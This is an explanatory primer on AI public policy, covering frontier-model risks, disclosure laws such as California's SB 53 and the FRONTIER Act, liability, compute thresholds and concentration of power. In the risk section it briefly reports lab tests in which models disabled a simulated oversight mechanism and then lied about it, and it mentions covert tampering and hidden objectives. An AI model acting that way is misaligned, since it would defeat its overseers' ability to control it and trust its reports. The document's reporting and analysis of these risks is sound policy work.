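# What taking AI risk seriously could mean as public policy: safety rules, changes to the law and limits on concentrated control

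## What risks are these policies meant to address, and what can governments do about them?

Public policy on advanced AI means the laws, regulations and government decisions about how companies build and release the most capable AI systems, who pays when those systems cause harm, and who controls them. In the United States, state lawmakers alone introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI. AI laws address very different risks. Colorado's AI Act concerns discrimination by automated decision systems, while California's SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or very large damage from an AI model (the thresholds for deaths and damage vary by statute).

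### Frontier models and the companies that make them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. "General-purpose" means one model can draft a contract, write software and interpret a photograph, whereas older programs usually did a single job. A frontier developer is a company or other organization that trains such a model.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard account of how developers do this. The report is a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts and deliberately makes no policy recommendations. Developers start with a neural network, which is a large web of simple processing units, and a huge collection of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run the data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of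 specialised chips. Whenever the network makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its units. These strengths are the model weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it. In post-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples, and they reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they don't. No one writes the model's behaviour line by line, so developers have to test the finished model to look for dangerous abilities.

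Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Lawmakers often decide which models a rule covers by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They write it as a power of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

Developers release models in two main ways. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access through a website or a software connection, which lets it watch for abuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, making an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and change. This greatly helps researchers and small firms, but the developer cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Some models are never released to the public, and outsiders know very little about how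 companies use them internally. Companies increasingly sell AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction.

At the end of 2026 the leading frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. They compete with Meta and with xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All five are American. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba make the strongest open-weight models.

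### What could go wrong

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and what they call systemic risks.

Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in a computer intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Malicious use also includes fraud with cloned voices and the use of AI to help build biological weapons.

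AI systems can malfunction and cause harm that nobody intended. An everyday problem is unreliability. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Safety researchers worry most about loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for the most severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The clearest examples in their report come from laboratories. When researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then, when questioned, made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 could not cause the severe cases, partly because agents lost track of what they were doing in long tasks. Agents have since become much better at long tasks,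 so that judgement is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. Experts still disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

Systemic risks come from millions of people and firms using AI at once, even where each use is harmless. Employment is one example. Studies of Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on overall employment, but other American research found that the number of younger workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while the number of older workers had held steady or grown. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models.

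Concentration of power has no chapter of its own in the report, and it fits none of the three groups well. The term means control over AI, or over what AI makes possible, by a small number of firms, officials or states. If one company's model were so far ahead that banks, hospitals and ministries all depended on it, the company could dictate terms to its customers and perhaps to its regulators, even if the model worked perfectly and nobody broke a law. *Mapping AI Policy* cites the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that highly concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators.

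Better engineering does not cure the risk of concentrated control, unlike the other risks. A model that always obeys its owner is less likely to escape human control, but it also gives its owner more power. Bengio and colleagues come closest to the subject in a passage on tampering, in which someone interferes with a model's development so that it covertly serves an individual or small group. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether such tampering would be feasible in practice.

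### The tools governments have

The most useful way to start sorting policy tools is by when they apply. Some rules apply before harm occurs, such as compulsory testing before a release, while others apply afterwards, such as a duty to report an accident. Lawsuits can compensate victims after harm, and the threat of having to pay damages makes companies more careful beforehand.

The case for acting before harm occurs is strongest when the harm would be fast or irreversible. A court can award money to the victims of an attack on a power grid, but it cannot undo the deaths. Preventive rules require someone to predict the harm, which is hard for a technology with so many uses, and a rule based on a bad guess burdens a great deal of harmless activity. Remedies after harm allow the law to develop from real cases, but only once people have been hurt. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that developers pay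 first for compliance with preventive rules and usually pass the bill on to consumers, whereas under a system of lawsuits the injured pay first and then try to recover the money. People without lawyers, or with losses too small to sue over, may therefore get nothing.

The tools also differ in what they target. The primer identifies seven kinds of actor that a law could reach in the chain from hardware production to harm: chip makers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, businesses that turn models into applications, online platforms, and end users. One company can fill several of these roles, as Google does. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish between rules aimed at the model, the developer, and the use.

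| Target | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Tests or official approval before release | Withdrawal of a model after a serious incident |
| The developer | A duty to publish safety plans | A duty to report incidents; damages |
| The use | A ban on AI therapy chatbots, as in Illinois | Penalties for making intimate deepfakes without consent |

Rules near the beginning of the chain are powerful but blunt. According to the primer, Nvidia has 80 to 95% of the market for designing AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. A government that controls exports at these points can reach developers it could never take to court. But chips have many uses, so the same restriction holds back both medical research and weapons research. Rules on use can be much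 more precise. A state can ban chatbots from acting as therapists without restricting other chatbots, provided it has enough inspectors to notice violations and can identify the people responsible, which is harder with foreign hackers than with hospitals.

Each of these choices also affects how concentrated power becomes. Keeping a dangerous capability away from criminals usually requires a central authority that decides who may have it. A few large developers are easier to supervise than dozens, and they have more to lose from a public penalty. But with many developers, one may catch a fault that another has missed, and a single company's mistake does less damage. Competition can also hurt safety when rivals cut corners to release first. *Mapping AI Policy* does not choose between a centralised and a decentralised industry, which seems right because the answer can differ between layers of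 the industry. For example, a government might welcome a few chip makers that it can monitor and still want thousands of competing applications.

### Three groups of policy, and where they collide

The main proposals fall into three groups. The first is safety rules on how companies build and release powerful models. California and New York already require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to report critical safety incidents, such as stolen model weights or loss of control. Under stronger proposals, a private body licensed by the government, called an independent verification organisation, would assess whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Licensing of models goes further and forbids companies to build or release a model without government approval. An emergency order lets a government restrict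 or shut down an existing model, much as the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

Another group of policies would change liability and other law. Under negligence, a developer pays for harm if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. A safe harbour protects companies from some liability if they meet a set standard. Legislatures must also decide how to treat AI agents that make purchases or sign agreements with no person watching.

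The remaining policies are meant to stop a few firms or officials from controlling AI and the information people get through it. Competition law is the familiar tool. Governments can also fund computing for people outside the big companies and set limits on how they themselves use AI.

Licensing is one example of how these aims can conflict. *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, proposed requiring an independent audit and a licence before the most advanced models could be distributed. The developer would have to prove the model safe, and the auditors could prohibit its release. The rule would cover any model that crossed at least one of several thresholds, such as 10^25 operations of training compute or 100 billion parameters (roughly, the number of its weights).

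If a developer wanted to publish the weights of a new model, and auditors found that it would give a novice usable help in making a pathogen, the licensing rule would stop the release. Probably nothing else would stop it in time, because nobody can recall published weights and a lawsuit would come too late. The danger is plausible enough that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out this kind of help.

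In a hypothetical example, approval takes six months and costs $30 million in tests, staff and legal work. That adds 6% to the bill for a company that spends $500 million on a model. It doubles the cost for a challenger that has found a way to train a competitive model for $30 million, and the challenger may run out of money while it waits. If enough challengers give up, a rule that prevents a catastrophe also leaves the market to the richest firms. Open-weight models intensify this conflict between safety and competition because they are the hardest to correct after release and also the cheapest way for outsiders to compete.

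The Future of Life Institute argued that the strictest requirements would not burden small developers, because they would apply only to the most advanced systems, which small developers could not afford to train anyway. It also proposed "public options", such as a national research computing programme, to spread access. The argument holds only while dangerous systems are expensive to train, and that is becoming less true. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers can cheaply pass on much of a strong model's ability to a smaller one by training it on the stronger model's outputs, in some cases with as few as 1,000 examples. A regulator that wants to cover every dangerous model then has reason to extend the rules to cheaper models, including those made by smaller firms.

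The objection can also be overstated. Competing at the frontier already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a modest testing fee would hardly change who can afford it. The conflict is more serious if approval costs are high relative to the cost of the model or if the rule also covers models below the frontier, and both depend on how the rule is designed.

### Who argues for what

Safety groups want binding rules on frontier developers soon, because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Many also want stronger liability, as do some people with quite different worries. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has argued that large developers should not be able to disclaim responsibility and leave it with their customers. The Center for AI Safety endorsed this view in *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*.

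Civil-liberties and antimonopoly groups are mainly concerned with who holds power. The AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* calls for strong antitrust enforcement and limits on collecting personal data, as well as tests before deployment. The Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration* also argues against corporate concentration. *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, in The American Conservative, describes a similar concern among some on the American right, who fear that AI will give vast power to a tiny, unaccountable elite.

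The AI industry is split over regulation and has spent heavily on both sides. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused political committees on the 2026 US elections. The Leading the Future network, funded in part by the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, argues that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. It wants a single federal law to override state laws (preemption). Anthropic gave $40 million to an organisation on the safety side. Both camps' motives are open to question. A rich developer can afford to comply with rules that would put a smaller rival out of business, and Leading the Future takes money from the president of OpenAI, which is itself an incumbent.

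People can be sceptical of early regulation without having a stake in the industry. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, largely welcomes a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies as a path to self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. However, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) accepts that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry, provided it replaces the patchwork of state laws.

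## Should governments act before serious harm has happened?

Hardly anyone wants governments to do nothing until a catastrophe happens. Much of the disagreement between these camps is about how much evidence of danger a government needs before it makes a rule, and what it should do in the meantime. Acting early can mean restricting models, hiring experts or securing hospital computers, and a good argument for one may be a bad argument for another.

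### The case for acting early

Even some people who dislike regulation accept that lawsuits are a poor remedy for irreversible harm. One is Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who now works at OpenAI. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI risk, he said sarcastically that a terrorist may well be liable for a pandemic, "and I look forward to suing them". He thinks AI companies have some responsibility to prevent misuse that experts have already described.

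Technology also moves faster than legislatures. In the summer of 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) uses the case to show how quickly a number in a statute goes out of date. The case supports acting early, since lawmakers who waited for DeepSeek would have been late, but it also supports waiting, since the legislature acted before DeepSeek's model and chose the wrong threshold.

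The most careful argument for starting now is about the government's own abilities. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, sets it out in five steps:

1. Within ten years, and possibly within two, AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security.
2. If it does, serious regulation may be necessary.
3. The federal government would almost certainly have to do that work. It has far more staff, expertise and money than any state, and national security is its job.
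4. An agency cannot learn to do complex regulatory work in days or even months.
5. The federal government should therefore start building expertise and capacity as soon as possible.

The first two steps are easy to accept because they are only about what may happen. The argument depends mostly on the fourth. Winter and Bullock say it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write legal powers flexible enough to be useful. Bullock's main evidence is what happened on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice took it away from everyone. He takes no position on whether this was wise, but he objects that the danger apparently surprised officials, who fell back on powers written for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

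One case cannot show how much a better-staffed agency would have helped. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast interview recorded soon afterwards, Ball attributed the government's reaction to a mix of real security concern, politics and unfamiliarity with frontier AI. More expertise would fix only the unfamiliarity.

Building government capacity also has support on the right. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says the federal government lacked the staff and technical ability to anticipate AI trends. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, from the conservative think tank AEI, adds that every improvised intervention sets a precedent, which can make the next one more arbitrary. In Congress, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million a year for the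 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models.

Winter and Bullock would go much further and spend an almost unlimited amount. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history justifies it. This goes too far, because although they warn against counterproductive interventions, their calculation leaves out the chance that a strong new agency does harm. Bullock concedes that CAISI's parent department might run the new programmes badly, because the commerce secretary has signalled scepticism about AI safety.

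The capacity argument gives no reason to restrict any model today, and Winter and Bullock oppose strict rules for now. They recall that Congress regulated home taping in 1992, just before the personal computer made most of the law obsolete. They do want governments to gather information early, from company reports, audits and protected whistleblowers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, held a similar position in 2025, when his company backed transparency laws. He now writes that the risks are "clearly here" and wants binding rules modelled on those for aviation.

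### Strengthening defences instead of restricting models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, would direct early effort elsewhere. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transform societies. They reject the view of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. They reason that a new ability takes a long time to change an economy because firms have to build products and reorganise work around it.

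The argument about slow adoption does not cover misuse, because criminals don't have to reorganise anything to use AI. For misuse, the same paper proposes resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defends this policy. It defines an intervention as more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. An intervention needs more justification for each of these features it has.

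Some opponents of restricting models argue mainly that it would not work for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, yet limiting their spread still took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. AI has no such bottleneck, because the methods are well known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps paid access to closed ones, and do it again for the next technology. The US government once treated encryption software as an arms export and investigated a programmer for releasing it, but encryption later became the basis of online banking.

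Resilience policies strengthen the defenses of likely targets, which helps whether or not an attacker uses AI. When worms first spread across the internet, companies responded by patching faster, improving their browsers and operating systems, and paying outsiders to report flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan want the same for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, with AI used to search for weaknesses before attackers do. Against biological attacks, they propose screening orders for synthetic biology products, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to defeat these controls.

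Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their proposal needs many agencies and thousands of organisations to do their part, and that the federal government is bad at that kind of work. Restricting a handful of companies is much easier. Resilience also spares AI companies but leaves hospitals or taxpayers to pay for better security. Months of delay can be useful if people use them to fix things. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and they put voluntary testing before release fairly low on their scale of extraordinary measures because it could give defenders a head start. They also share Bullock's support for transparency and audits.

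They have kept to this position as models have improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep rising quickly and to remain widely available, and they say that resilience "must become central". But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. That possibility is less remote than it was in 2025. Engineers at some frontier developers report that AI writes most of the code for the next generation of models. However, Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by frontier agents. That test is worth repeating often, as they plan to do, because the result can be out of date within months.

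### Waiting until the problem is clearer

Ball's objection to early rules is more about government than technology. He told 80,000 Hours that a democratic government is mostly supposed to respond to the public's impulses. His main fear is that early mistakes could last, because rules are hard to remove once agencies and companies have organised themselves around them. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised how this could go wrong: lawmakers might guard against rogue AI when the real problem is concentrated power, regulate models when they should regulate companies, or create a body that the AI industry captures.

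Ball's best example is continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills on the job. Developers might achieve it by giving models an enormous working memory, in which case the rules would hardly need to change. Or they might build models that update their own weights as they work, in which case the results of a safety test done before release might no longer apply to the model in use. Ball doesn't know which will happen and doesn't want a statute based on either assumption.

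Ball makes exceptions for well-defined threats. Experts are almost certain that a large enough quantum computer would break today's encryption, so it makes sense to develop and install replacements now. He puts biosecurity and cyberdefence in the same class, though their problems are less sharply defined. These exceptions are close to resilience, so his disagreement with the advocates of early action is mostly about rules for the models themselves.

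Even there, Ball has shifted. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53, its milder successor, in 2025, partly because the release of OpenAI's first "reasoning" model convinced him that abilities would rise quickly. Wiblin pressed him on the danger of leaving things until the last minute. A government that waits may act too late, and starting early gives it time to see how a rule works and revise it. Ball replied that being 60 or 70% confident in a vision of the future is not enough to impose policies on many people. That standard is sensible for a sweeping law but much too high for a precaution against disaster that imposes little burden. People insure their houses, for example, even though the houses will almost certainly never burn down.

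Ball says he had expected models with dangerous hacking abilities in late 2025 or early 2026, which is roughly when they arrived. This slightly weakens his argument, because if a careful observer can foresee a dangerous capability a year ahead, a government has less reason to wait for it. Ball could fairly reply that it is easier to predict a capability than to know which rule will deal with it.

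In his 2026 statements, Ball worries more about the state than about waiting itself. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* he calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity", and he told The Cognitive Revolution that a government monopoly on frontier AI could lead to very frightening outcomes for civil liberties. He supports the state-level transparency laws, and he and Kevin Frazier, a senior editor at Lawfare, have proposed voluntary government testing of new models. As OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Ball now has a stake in light regulation, though he held most of these views before he joined.

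### What the evidence says about biology and software

Pandemics are the standard example of a harm that cannot be undone, and a randomised experiment has now tested whether AI helps beginners with the relevant laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without instruction on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

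| Outcome | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for cell culture came close (P = 0.059). The AI group did get further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

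The trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes things worse) to 2.62. This is good evidence against a huge effect but only weak evidence about a modest one. A real attack would also be harder than the trial, because the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. However, the models were those of summer 2025, and trained biologists might get more out of them than novices did. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which had a seat on the advisory board but no authority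 over the design.

The trial supports Kapoor and Narayanan on one policy point. The need for hands-on skill was a serious obstacle in 2025, so it is worth guarding the physical steps on the way to a weapon. But the trial does not show how long that obstacle will last.

The evidence of danger is much stronger for attacks on software, which need no laboratory skills. Winter and Bullock quote reporting that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, had found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical". A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Winter and Bullock note that it would probably have been legal to release such a model to the public without warning.

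Mythos Preview's results cast doubt on a premise of the resilience argument. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders adapted to them. These tools include fuzzers, which bombard a program with inputs until it breaks. Yet after years of such testing, the model still found thousands of unknown flaws, so past experience with these tools is less reassuring than it seems. It matters a great deal who finds a flaw first, because an AI developer can warn the software's maker, whereas a criminal can use the flaw before anyone has a fix.

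In October 2026 a hacker used AI agents to breach more than one hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The breaches were far from a catastrophe, but a government that acts on cybersecurity now is responding to harm that has already happened as well as to forecasts.

### When does an early rule pay for itself?

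A break-even calculation shows how likely a disaster has to be before a rule is worth its cost. The figures that follow are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion loss. Each year it saves, on average, the probability of the loss times one tenth of $1 trillion, which is $100 billion. The rule pays for itself when that saving exceeds $1 billion, so the yearly probability has to be above 1%:

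break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ (share of risk removed × size of loss)

| Change to the example | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Cost falls to $100 million | 0.1% |
| Cost rises to $10 billion | 10% |
| Rule removes half the risk | 0.2% |
| Rule removes a hundredth of the risk | 10% |
| Loss is $100 billion | 10% |
| Loss is $10 trillion | 0.1% |

A 1% chance each year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade. Many people who worry about AI would put the risk higher and many sceptics would put it far lower, but the other inputs matter just as much.

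The cost should be the easiest of these to establish, yet dollar figures for frontier safety laws are scarce. The most concrete estimate comes from Winter and Bullock, who favour such laws. They say a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. They call the burden of audits greater but still "fairly minimal". Their estimate covers sending the reports but not the testing and security work the reports would describe. However, much of that work is not a cost of the law, because the leading developers already do it voluntarily. Compliance would cost $1 billion a year only if five companies spent $200 million each, which is hard to believe of a disclosure law. A licensing rule that delayed releases for months could easily cost more.

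It is harder to judge how much risk a rule removes. If open-weight models match a restricted capability within six months, and attackers are willing to wait, a restriction on its own may remove almost no risk. It removes more if defenders use the six months to patch their systems. A rule that binds only American developers also removes less if Chinese developers catch up quickly.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that the federal government could estimate the size and likelihood of the loss by requiring insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. The prices would rest on judgement, but setting them would at least require people to write down their assumptions.

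The calculation so far includes only financial losses. If the disaster also killed 100,000 people, and the government valued each life at $10 million, the loss would double to $2 trillion and the break-even probability would fall from 1% to 0.5%. Delaying the benefits of new models would raise it. If the rule held models back for two months, and the lost benefits ran at $30 billion a year, the cost would rise by $5 billion and the break-even probability, leaving out deaths, would rise from 1% to 6%. Proposals to slow AI development deliberately would need a still higher probability of disaster to break even.

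The sum also ignores what a government might learn by waiting. Suppose there is an even chance that the danger is real, with a yearly probability of 4%, and an even chance that it doesn't exist. One year from now, everyone will know which. With the original costs, the rule gains $3 billion a year if the danger is real and loses $1 billion a year if it isn't. Over ten years, the average results are:

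- adopt the rule now and never repeal it: a gain of $10 billion
- wait a year and adopt it only if the danger is real: $13.5 billion
- adopt it now and repeal it if the danger is not real: $14.5 billion

So it is better to wait if rules are as hard to remove as Ball believes, and to start now if legislatures can repeal their mistakes. A law that expires unless the legislature renews it is one way to get the third result. But the $13.5 billion gain from waiting depends on the government having a working rule in place the moment it learns the truth. If it then needs three more years to hire staff and write the rule, the gain drops to $9 billion. On these invented numbers, having the capacity ready is worth $4.5 billion over the decade, compared with the $1 billion that Obernolte and Trahan's draft would spend on CAISI in the same period.

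## Which developers should be covered, and what should they have to disclose?

Disclosure rules are the least restrictive binding rules on frontier models. They let a developer build and release what it likes, but require it to tell the government, and usually the public, what it is doing about catastrophic risk. Because these rules impose little burden, even a small reduction in risk can justify them. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

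A complete disclosure law requires developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and to tell the government about dangerous incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers.

### What developers would have to publish and report

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, spells out the first three parts in detail. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a much broader draft that, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, covered topics from workforce development to international standards.

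Under the bill, a developer's safety framework must explain which capabilities the developer would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The framework must also cover how the developer secures model weights and responds to incidents. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish a justification for any significant change within 30 days of making it.

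The model report comes out no later than the model itself. It states the intended uses, any restrictions, the results of each assessment of catastrophic risk, and how far outsiders took part. A developer can black out trade secrets or security details if it explains why and sends the full version to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Larger developers must also send this official a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

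Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count)

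The developer must report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

"Catastrophic risk" here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also come after a model helps with a weapon, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so developers would not have to assess what officials might lawfully do with a model. It also does not cover a gradual concentration of power.

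### What is in force in December 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework, follow it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about new models and report incidents.

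New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it, and the new text closely follows California's law. The main differences are a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new office with some power to write rules, within the state's Department of Financial Services.

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in 2026. Bullock describes its transparency provisions as substantially identical to those of California and New York. The act also requires developers to hire outside auditors, though this requirement had not taken effect when he wrote in July. It gives no state agency explicit power to specify the details.

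The European Union's AI Act requires more than disclosure. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, whatever the developer's revenue. The developer must assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, turns these general duties into specific steps, and developers who sign can use it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, but the public may see only summaries.

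The duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2, 2026, and four months is too short a time to judge how strict it will be.

| Law | Status | Who needs a framework | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
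|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million yearly revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and Code | In force; fines since August 2026 | Over 10^25 operations | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
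| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Over 10^26 operations, with tests of revenue and spending | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation per day |

The FRONTIER Act has bipartisan sponsors and the endorsement of a top OpenAI executive, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but it has not moved quickly. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. That month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor. If the FRONTIER Act passes, it will override the closely related state laws.

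### Should the law count computing power, revenue or spending?

All these laws use training compute to decide which models matter. For the usual kind of language model, there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, about two when the model processes the token and about four more when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the model. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models only the active parameters count.

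Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold of 10^26. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24, about a twenty-eighth of the American threshold and well below the European one.

Compute is a useful test because a developer can calculate it before training starts, without waiting to see what the model can do. But developers can easily stay just below a threshold. If the first developer cut its data to 16 trillion tokens, it would use 9.6 × 10^25 operations and avoid coverage, probably with a model almost as good. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so another 5 × 10^24 operations of such training would put the model over the threshold.

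Models trained to copy larger ones are a bigger problem. If the 40-billion-parameter model learned mainly from the outputs of the trillion-parameter one, the bill would probably still not cover it, because its definition does not mention the computing that went into the larger model. The Under Secretary must take account of more efficient training methods but can only raise the thresholds. Lowering one would take a new act of Congress. Allowing only increases is a serious mistake when the technology keeps getting cheaper, and it would be easy to fix.

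Exempting developers with low revenue protects startups from paperwork they can't afford. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a company can have a powerful model long before it has many customers.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies instead of models. The rules could apply to companies whose total spending on AI research and development passes a threshold, which would exempt small firms. Their case rests partly on how quickly training methods change. "Reasoning" models, for example, gain ability by doing more computing when they answer a question, which a count of training operations misses. They also argue that many risks come from what a company does across all its models. Poor security exposes the weights of every model it owns, and it may use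 its most dangerous model internally for months without releasing it.

Their approach fits disclosure well, because a safety framework mostly describes how a company behaves. But it would miss a small firm that made a dangerous model cheaply, and it could cover a rich company whose AI only recommends films. Separating these cases still requires some test of what the models can do.

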